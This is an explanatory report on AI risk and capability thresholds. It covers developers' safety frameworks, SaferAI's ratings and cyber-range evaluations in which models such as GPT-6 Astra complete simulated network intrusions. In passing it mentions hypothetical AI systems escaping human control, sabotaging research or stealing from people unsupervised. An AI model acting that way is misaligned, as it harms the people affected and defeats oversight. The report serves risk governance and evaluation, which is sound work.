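Copying a limit from another industry would not settle how much harm from AI is too much. In one survey of industries and countries, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, so a regulator could find a precedent for almost any number in between.

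### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Developers mostly base their decisions on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled because they refer directly to the harm society wants to avoid. A capability may be harmless, or dangerous only when criminals have access to it and defences are weak. Risk thresholds can also express the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, so that a company does not spend heavily on reducing one risk while tolerating a much larger one. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

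The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. There have been few incidents, and no single party has all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on potential attackers. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, which is easy to do when the risk is so uncertain. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among several assessors. For a biological attack, one might judge how much a model helps an attacker come up with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the material, and others how much it helps with the later steps, so that no single assessor controls the final figure.

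Their advice is to use both kinds of threshold, in this order:

1. Define the acceptable level of risk.
2. Build threat models for the harms in question.
3. Use them to find the level of ability at which the risk would become unacceptable without further safeguards, and set the capability threshold there.
4. Test models against the capability threshold, and rely mainly on the result when deciding whether to proceed.

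The risk threshold should inform these decisions but not determine them. A company might also compare its risk estimates directly with the threshold, and notify its board or a regulator if they exceed it.

Basing a capability threshold on a risk estimate moves the uncertain estimate to an earlier stage, where any error becomes part of the threshold and is harder to notice. This is still worthwhile, because assessors can make the estimate before a finished model is waiting for release, and outsiders can criticise it if the company publishes its reasoning. Setting a threshold without a risk estimate also involves a judgement about acceptable risk, but nobody has written it down.

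### What experts wanted from thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, 166 took part.

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
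| Companies should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Different types of harm should have different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy | 1.22 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
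| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts agreed that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions, but they had no strong view on whether exceeding one should trigger a strict rule. They weakly supported using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. Participants from private companies were neutral on average (−0.08) about a closely related statement, that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, while the others agreed (0.70).

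Outside verification, which they want most, is harder without the numerical limits they only weakly support. An auditor can check whether a company's estimate is above 1 in 10,000, but has much less to go on if the limit is a "material" risk.

The survey is weaker evidence on whether thresholds are a good idea. Schuett and colleagues did not ask that question, and they acknowledge that their wording may have implied that thresholds were desirable. Jonas Schuett also co-wrote the earlier publication arguing for risk thresholds, so the two are not fully independent.

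Setting a separate limit for each type of harm does not limit the total. A model could stay just below its limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control and still carry more combined risk than anybody would have accepted. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that developers' frameworks usually judge risks one at a time and often do not explain how to add them up. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model or could be offset by a reduction in another risk. Some harms, such as discrimination and the loss of public trust, may be impossible to measure in the same units as deaths or financial losses.

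### Absolute and marginal risk

The limits so far could apply to absolute risk, the total chance of a harm, or to marginal risk, the part that a particular model adds. Criminals attacked hospitals' computers before they had AI, so attributing every such attack to a new model would make little sense. Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, and absolute risk where it creates a new one, such as a system that escapes human control. They add that the increase should be measured as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks adds far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

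Marginal risk depends on a baseline, and companies have not agreed on one. The baselines Ziosi and colleagues list are human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model, and competitors' models. If the baseline includes whatever is already on the market, it rises each time somebody releases a more dangerous model.

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1% without AI, and a rule allows each new model to add up to 0.2 percentage points. The first company's model raises the chance to 1.2%. A second company takes 1.2% as its baseline and raises the chance to 1.4%. After ten such releases the chance is 3%, even though every company has obeyed the rule. If they had all measured from the original 1%, the second release would have broken the rule. Ziosi and colleagues compare this gradual increase to the boiling frog.

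A developer that only matches a competitor can report a marginal risk of zero. This is partly reasonable, because withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can use an equally capable one. Karnofsky reasoned similarly when he suggested letting a developer proceed if a rival was about to build the same thing. But Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company counts the models it expects from its rivals, each can justify a reckless release by pointing to the others.

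European transport regulators have a similar rule that a new system may not be more dangerous than the best existing ones. It works better there because a new railway signalling system usually replaces an old one. A new AI model is normally available alongside its competitors, so the number of ways to cause harm can grow even if no model is more dangerous than the last.

A standard could prevent the drift by fixing the baseline at a particular date, or at a world without advanced AI, and by requiring companies to also report the absolute risk. The two state laws already do something like this for information. Developers can discount what people could have learned from another source, but a foundation model, such as a rival's chatbot, does not count as one.

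### Cases that the definitions handle badly

Both the laws and the formula are difficult to apply to the combined harm from several models. If 20 models each carry a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2% in a year and 18% in ten years. Every developer could still be within its own limit. To control the total risk, a regulator would have to set a limit for all models combined and divide it among the developers, reducing each developer's share whenever a new company entered the market.

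Several models may also contribute to one attack. Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for a particular act. Suppose a terrorist gets a crucial instruction from one model but could have gotten it from either of two others. The attack would have happened without the first model, so under this test that model did not cause it. The same reasoning would clear either of the others if the terrorist had used it instead, even though the attack required one of the three. "Materially contribute" is a better standard here because it does not require a model to be indispensable. New York's law does, however, let a developer argue that another person or company may be responsible.

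Long causal chains make it hard to decide which harms to attribute to a model. Suppose a model finds a flaw in hospital software for an honest researcher, who publishes it. A gang uses the publication to write a program that exploits the flaw, hospitals lose their records, and 60 patients die. The deaths would not have happened without the model, but its user meant no harm and three groups of people made decisions in between. The attack would probably fall outside the state definitions because people carried it out.

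Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold could cover only direct effects, including harm caused by malicious users but not harm such as workers losing their jobs to AI, though they accept that the boundary is blurry. New York's original law was narrower and required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That test would exclude most long causal chains, and possibly some short ones, because even a very dangerous model will probably not lead to a catastrophe in any given year.

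Slow harms have no single event to count. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that an earlier draft of SB 53 covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law refers only to a single incident. If a model running without supervision stole $1,000 from each of two million people over a year, the loss would be $2 billion. The draft would have covered this as a scheme, but under the final wording a developer could argue that there were two million separate incidents, each far below the threshold.

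Psychological harm can build up in the same way. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations in which, they write, ChatGPT gave him harmful advice. Even if a hundred people died this way, the deaths would occur separately and would not clearly involve any of the kinds of conduct listed in the state laws.

A standard could cover slow harms by limiting the total harm in a year instead of the harm from one event. The formula would then be P(total harm during T ≥ S) ≤ p. Someone would have to work out how many of the year's thefts or deaths would have occurred without the model, which is much harder than investigating one disaster. The information would also arrive only after the model had been in use for months, whereas a developer needs a threshold it can apply before release.

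## The capability thresholds developers have written

A developer can apply a threshold before release only if it depends on something the developer already knows or can test. Training compute, the number of calculations that go into making a model, meets this condition because the company plans and pays for it in advance. The laws in California and New York use it to define which models they cover. But compute is a crude measure of danger, and most developers base their thresholds on what a model can do.

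### Why training compute is a poor measure of danger

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover today's model but miss equally capable later ones.

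The figure also leaves out whatever happens after training. Anterola and colleagues cite tests in which AI agents did up to 59% better at a simulated cyberattack when they could process 100 million tokens (fragments of text) instead of 10 million, with no change to their training. The figure doesn't show what a model has learned either. A model trained mostly on court judgments and one trained mostly on virology papers could have used the same amount of computing.

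Compute is more useful for deciding when to test. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full round of tests whenever "effective compute", which accounts for better algorithms, had grown fourfold, or whenever six months of later improvements had built up. If the compute estimate is wrong, the tests come too early or too late, but the company still measures what the model can do.

### How a capability threshold works

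Around the time of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the developer adequately reduced them. Twelve companies have since published safety frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The Seoul promise concerns risk, but nine of the twelve policies METR compared in 2025 use capability thresholds. A company can test a model's capabilities itself, but the risk also depends on how many people want to carry out an attack and how good the defences are.

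A capability threshold links a level of ability to a test for it and the safeguards a model at that level requires. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, or if the model had crossed it and Anthropic had put a stronger set of safeguards, known as ASL-3, in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not introduce adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level.

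"Sufficiently far away" implies a safety margin, which is needed because a model can improve between rounds of tests. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic called for a sixfold margin in scale. It dropped the figure a year later because it could not yet confidently predict how large the margin should be.

At the same time, Anthropic downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication, the capability ARC Evals had started with. If a model reached this level, Anthropic would now run more tests and speed up its preparations, but would no longer automatically strengthen its safeguards. The company had concluded that replication at the level it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3 protection. It had adopted the original threshold provisionally while it worked out what the threat was.

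### Choosing the capabilities

Karnofsky calls these thresholds "tripwires". In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, he proposed five criteria for choosing them:

- A model with the capability would add to the risks society already faces, through a plausible threat model.
- Reducing that risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards.
- The possible damage is very large. He looked for a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. Both figures are well above the $1 billion in the two state laws.
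- The description is clear enough to guide the design of a test.
- Models might acquire the capability fairly soon.

The criterion about safeguards is there because a company can adopt easy safeguards without waiting for a threshold. Difficult ones, such as protecting a model against theft by a foreign intelligence service, are expensive and slow down research, so a company needs to know when they become necessary.

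### The wording for biological and cyber misuse

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for biological weapons, but only OpenAI and Google DeepMind have one for cyberattacks. The table paraphrases version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from September 2025.

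| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower threshold | Can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None |
| Anthropic, higher threshold | Can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon | None |
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automates finding and exploiting useful security flaws |
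| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a threat without human intervention | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm at "severe scale" | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at "severe scale" |

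Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was apparently still in force in mid-November 2026. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) found nothing on the company's policy page newer than its August risk report. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, but it was still applying the existing thresholds in September.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes how much harm would result. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. This might happen if the model could automate attacks on company networks but each attack did little damage. They still consider the two thresholds close enough to harmonise, because both are about help that makes large attacks on defended targets possible. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at either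 of the other companies.

The baselines also differ. For its higher biological threshold, Anthropic compares the model with a world in which people have only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's baseline for its lower biological threshold is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's baseline for its cyber threshold is a world without generative AI. All three baselines are fixed, so they do not rise when a competitor releases a more dangerous model. OpenAI does not state a baseline for its cyber thresholds.

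### What an outsider could test

Some of the wording sets conditions that an independent tester could reproduce. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a "basic technical background", so a tester would know whom to recruit. For the higher threshold, its footnotes describe a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Perhaps a few hundred people in the world have the expertise the model would replace, and the weapon would have to be capable of causing an event at least as bad as COVID-19. "Without human intervention" is also fairly easy to check, because the record of a run shows whether anyone stepped in.

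"Significantly help" is harder to interpret. Suppose 200 science graduates attempt a harmless task that resembles part of making a weapon. Of the 100 who use only a search engine, 5 succeed, and of the 100 who also use the model, 10 succeed. The model has doubled the success rate, but 90 people with access to it still failed. Two assessors could disagree about whether this is significant help without either misusing the words. A threshold that required the success rate to at least double would settle the question, but someone would first have to justify choosing doubling.

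Google DeepMind's term "severe scale" is even harder for an outsider to apply. The threshold depends on expected harm, so a tester would have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Even if everyone accepted the estimate, the tester could not compare it with the threshold, which includes no number.

OpenAI's Critical threshold falls between these cases. A tester can check whether a model breaks into a protected system, but has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes one "hardened". The High threshold also requires judgment, because it covers only flaws that are "operationally relevant". Anterola and colleagues mention TitanCA, a project whose automated agents found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. If those flaws were in obscure programs, they might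 matter less to an attacker than one flaw in a common email server.

California's SB 53 may encourage companies to keep the wording of their thresholds vague. Anterola and colleagues note that the state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for falling short of a threshold shared by all developers. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and add that what would count as a violation is legally unclear. A court could recognise a breach if a company had promised safeguards once its model doubles a novice's chance of success, but a company that promised them once the model "significantly helps" will usually have a defence.

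### Anthropic's difficulty with its biological threshold

Companies struggle to apply this wording even with full access to their own models. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it explained that several models had come close to important thresholds, but it could not tell whether they had crossed them. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), the company thought the available biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but such ambiguous evidence made that difficult.

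Anthropic had faced the same problem with automated AI research. In February 2026, it wrote on its policy page that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for such research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It responded by preparing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, in case the threshold already applied.

A company can also respond to an uncertain result in biology by adding the safeguards without waiting for proof. Anthropic's current policy partly takes this approach, since the company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include automatic filters that block dangerous requests, special access for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and measures against theft of the model. However, the filters will block some legitimate biologists, possibly because of a danger that the model does not pose.

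The uncertainty is more serious at the higher threshold, where much more expensive protection may be needed. If the tests cannot show whether a science graduate could make a known weapon, they are unlikely to show whether a professional team could develop a new one.

### Two models in April 2026

In April 2026 two companies had models that could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, although it had succeeded in only 3 in an earlier evaluation. The best models from February had not succeeded at all.

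With so few attempts, the difference between the two models may be partly luck. If they were equally capable and succeeded eight times in total, Mythos Preview would lead by at least this much about one time in 12. But on this evidence, it was clearly not the less dangerous model.

OpenAI had a cyber threshold that it could apply to GPT-5.5. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company recognised the model's first complete attacks as the point where it reached a meaningful level of capability. Anthropic had no equivalent, so no result from Mythos Preview, however strong, could have triggered a cyber threshold. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that automated cyberattacks "could pose serious risks" but left both the threshold and the safeguards undecided. In February 2026, two months before these results, it removed the category from the policy without settling either.

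Anthropic continued to test its models for cyber capabilities, and its policy left it free to restrict access or add safeguards. But outsiders had no published commitment to check any precautions it took against, and the company could have changed or dropped those precautions without departing from its framework.

Anterola and colleagues propose a shared threshold, under which developers would strengthen their safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with the number of attempts and the amount of computing fixed in advance. Both models would have met this condition, so both would have needed stronger safeguards. The condition is much easier to verify than "sufficient uplift", though it depends on the simulation being a good guide to real attacks.

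### What happened when OpenAI's Astra reached a threshold

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be at the Critical level, the company's highest cyber threshold. OpenAI had already paused some work on the model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, many research tasks involving Astra or cyberattacks were to stay paused until they met a stricter security standard. OpenAI had also stopped one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run, though it said these measures were due to a general tightening of standards as well as the Hugging Face attack.

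On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI slowed down on evidence that Astra might have the capability, two weeks before the company was sure. It did not need to know how many criminals would use the model or how much damage they would do.

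The same events also show how easily a company can change its thresholds when they begin to matter. OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or crossing levels that, in many cases, dated from 2023. There are good reasons to do this, since a company learns a lot about a danger as its models get closer to it, and some old thresholds will turn out to be in the wrong place, as Anthropic decided about replication. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also adding protections, including monitoring that would increase its computing costs by about 20%. But when a company revises a threshold just as its own product reaches it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is fixing a mistake or relaxing the threshold to suit the product.

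### How SaferAI rates the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the twelve published frameworks in 2025. They used 65 criteria in four areas, each with its own weight, and drew on risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each company on each criterion, giving 780 scores in all, and accompanied each score with supporting quotations from the framework, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

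A framework could earn partial credit. On whether the company had an executive in charge of risk, the median score was zero. Anthropic scored 75% because it described such a position in detail, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% because they mentioned a related role without describing it properly.

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion.

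| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies could improve most in governance, where they can borrow methods such as internal audits from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A company that copied every good idea in use would score lowest on analysing and evaluating risks, the area closest to measurement, where it would get less than 40%.

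The assessors looked for written commitments without judging how good they were or whether the company kept them, so a company that scores 34% is not necessarily twice as safe as one that scores 17%. They acknowledge that the scoring is subjective. The benchmark also comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is at SaferAI and co-wrote the ratings, so the scores partly measure how closely developers have followed SaferAI's own advice. Anthropic's first-place score predates the rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

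### Are threshold policies good risk management?

Stelling and colleagues criticize the vague wording and, like Koessler and colleagues, want companies to state how much risk they will accept and derive their capability thresholds from that limit. They also want each company to work out in advance how well its safeguards must perform. Without a stated limit, outsiders cannot tell when a company starts to accept more risk. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate.

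The usual reply is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably enough for that. Stelling and colleagues quote the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, on "the unique challenge of preparing for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged". A capability threshold lets a company act on what it can observe, as with Astra. If OpenAI had waited for a reliable estimate of the risk, it would probably have had no reason to pause in August.

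This is a convincing argument for using capabilities as triggers, but a much weaker one for thresholds that outsiders can't test, or for letting companies reserve the right to decide what to do once a threshold is crossed. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. They conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for outsiders who want to hold it to account.

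Anthropic has moved further towards discretion and no longer promises to pause automatically when adequate safeguards are not ready. TuttoTech reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that if one company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Karnofsky supported the change. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky now thinks such specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. He had earlier hoped that company policies would develop into enforceable standards.

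Anthropic's current policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help a professional team develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers protect the model well enough to stop most theft attempts by leading state-backed hackers. Anthropic itself promises only to apply safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, extend them to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It may do more, but the policy doesn't oblige it to provide the protection it considers necessary for a model that crosses this threshold.

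Mowshowitz's follow-up post describes the policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", which readers can rely on only as far as they trust Anthropic. Anthropic still has some firmer obligations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It must also publish a risk report every three to six months that includes any thresholds it believes its models have crossed.

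A company can also use its discretion to be more careful than its rules require. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's policy allows a pause whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, but it sets no condition for ending a voluntary pause. Anthropic can therefore resume releases without having to show outsiders that the danger has fallen below any particular level.

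## Tests that show whether a threshold has been crossed

A company that sets a capability threshold needs a test that shows when a model has reached it. Anthropic lacked a good enough test for biological weapons, so it could not tell whether its models had crossed the threshold. The ability to carry out cyberattacks is easier to test, because a tester can build a copy of a company's network and let a model attack it without hurting anyone.

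### From a threat model to a level

Testers start with a threat model, which determines what they test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends specifying the harmful outcome, who is attempting it, what they already have, and which obstacle the model removes. A ransomware gang, for example, may have money and a way to collect ransoms but nobody skilled enough to work through a large network. A suitable test would measure whether a model can supply that skill. The model's ability to write convincing emails would matter much less if the gang could already write them.

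Testers next try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They give the model tools, try different instructions, switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse, and let it work for long enough, usually measured in tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit on computing changed how difficult a task AI agents could solve and how fast the most advanced models appeared to be improving. A company could therefore get a low score without lying by setting a low limit.

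Models are inconsistent, so testers also have to run each task several times. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a way to turn the results into a level:

1. Sort the tasks by difficulty.
2. Run each one several times and calculate the success rate at each difficulty.
3. Plot the rates as a curve, which normally falls from nearly 100% on easy tasks to nearly zero on the hardest.
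4. Choose a cut-off in advance, such as 10%, and find the difficulty at which the curve crosses it.

Suppose a tester makes 50 attempts at each of five difficulties.

| Difficulty | Successes in 50 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 98% |
| 2 | 40 | 80% |
| 3 | 22 | 44% |
| 4 | 6 | 12% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% |

The curve crosses 10% just past difficulty 4, so this is a level 4 model. A 50% cut-off would put it slightly below level 3. The right cut-off depends on the threat. Criminals who can attack a thousand companies need only a low success rate, but an attacker with only one chance needs a high one.

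A couple of runs can change the level a model is assigned. If two of the six successes at difficulty 4 had been failures, the success rate at that difficulty would have been 8% and the model would not have reached level 4. The variety of tasks matters too, because 50 attempts at one task show only how reliably the model solves that task.

Most attacks require several abilities, and there may be more than one way to carry them out. Irregular therefore lists each combination of abilities that would be enough for an attack, and counts a model as a risk if it has all the abilities in any one combination. For example, a model that can only write deceptive emails could not attack a large company's network by itself, but it would be far more dangerous if it also had basic skill at moving from one machine to another.

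Looking at results from only one difficulty level can hide a large improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 cyber challenges and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest tier.

### Choosing a key risk indicator

A key risk indicator is a quantity, such as a test score, used to gauge the level of risk. Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI set three requirements for these indicators. An indicator must be unsaturated, meaning that the best models still score well below the maximum. Independent testers must have validated it by repeating the results. It must be relevant to the risk, so that a higher score means a model could do more harm. Anterola and colleagues applied these requirements to six possible indicators of cyber risk.

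| Test | Unsaturated? | Independently validated? | Relevant to the risk? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | No, about 93% | Yes, by several companies | Partly, since it has no long attacks | Excluded |
| The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network | Yes, at most 22 of 32 steps on average | Not yet | Highly | Main indicator |
| BountyBench | Yes, at most 5 of 47 tasks at the first try | Yes | Moderately, since it covers one phase of an attack | Secondary indicator |
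| CyberGym, 1,507 tasks based on real security flaws | Yes, about 20% | Partly, in one public study | Highly | Candidate |
| CyberGym, part of the set in OpenAI's own setup | No, 81.8% | No | Unknown | Excluded |
| VulnLMP | Unknown | No | Unknown | Excluded |

None of the six fully meets all three requirements. Even the main indicator falls short on validation, because no independent group has replicated AISI's results, although AISI has used it on many models. Models may also be closer to the maximum score on CyberGym than the 20% in the table suggests. That figure comes from a 2025 study, and GPT-5.5 has since scored 81.8% on part of the set, although OpenAI's different setup makes the two figures hard to compare.

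The requirements can also conflict. Publishing a test lets other people repeat it, but also lets developers train on its tasks, deliberately or by accident. A realistic simulation is more relevant than a set of puzzles, but few organisations can afford to build one.

A model may also score high because a test uses old material. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of cyber skills, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt from recent security flaws, according to a blog post of the same title by the technology company noze. Astra may have learned about the older flaws during training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the 100% does not show that it can exploit every flaw an attacker might find.

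### The Last Ones

AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network, to test whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself. Models could already solve many short hacking puzzles, but a real intrusion can involve dozens of steps that build on one another. According to AISI, the network has about 20 machines in four sections, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

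The model starts inside the network without login details. Without human help, it has to explore, obtain credentials, move between machines and take control of the whole network. AISI normally runs each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run, and counts the steps the model completes.

The table combines figures from Anterola and colleagues with AISI's own. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each result, roughly the range of true success rates compatible with it.

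| Model | Release | Average steps | Complete attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7, with only 10 million tokens | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0 to 22% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's report | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% |
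| GPT-5.5, in a later AISI report | April 2026 | Not given | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | Not given | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |

The average number of steps gave some warning, rising from 11 to 16 between two Claude models released three months apart while the number of complete attacks stayed at zero. A developer that tracked only complete attacks would have seen no change until April.

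AISI explained that Mythos Preview's improvement from three completions of The Last Ones to six came with a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. The newer version was also the first model to complete another range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It was probably more capable, but the results on The Last Ones are weak evidence of that, because if two equally capable versions had nine successes between them, the newer one would lead by at least three nearly one time in five.

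Models that anyone can download are not far behind. GLM-5.2, one of these open-weight models, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier. GLM-5.2's developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded or change the safeguards on them.

The Last Ones is much easier than a real attack because the network is small, nobody is defending it, and the model does not have to break in from outside. A model that completes it can carry out a long attack on a weak network, but may not be able to break into a well-defended one, such as a bank's.

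### The harder range that fell in December 2026

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy has much stronger security than The Last Ones and lacks the route that designers planted there for the model to find. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

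AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI tested them, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an infrastructure fault cut short one further run.

These results put the 95% intervals at about 74% to 100% and 72% to 100%, so the success rate cannot distinguish the two models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for a run by GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Cost can remain a useful measure after the success rate has reached its maximum, because more people can afford to repeat a cheaper attack.

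A setup mistake made the test easier than AISI had intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the models could reach more internal systems at the start than they should have, though they still had no login details. AISI plans to correct the mistake and to test models starting both outside and inside the network.

The simulation also had automatic protection but no security staff watching for intruders, and one important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could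 evade a capable security team.

AISI said the models' abilities probably exceeded what it had reported, because it did not measure how much more they could do with a larger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding them.

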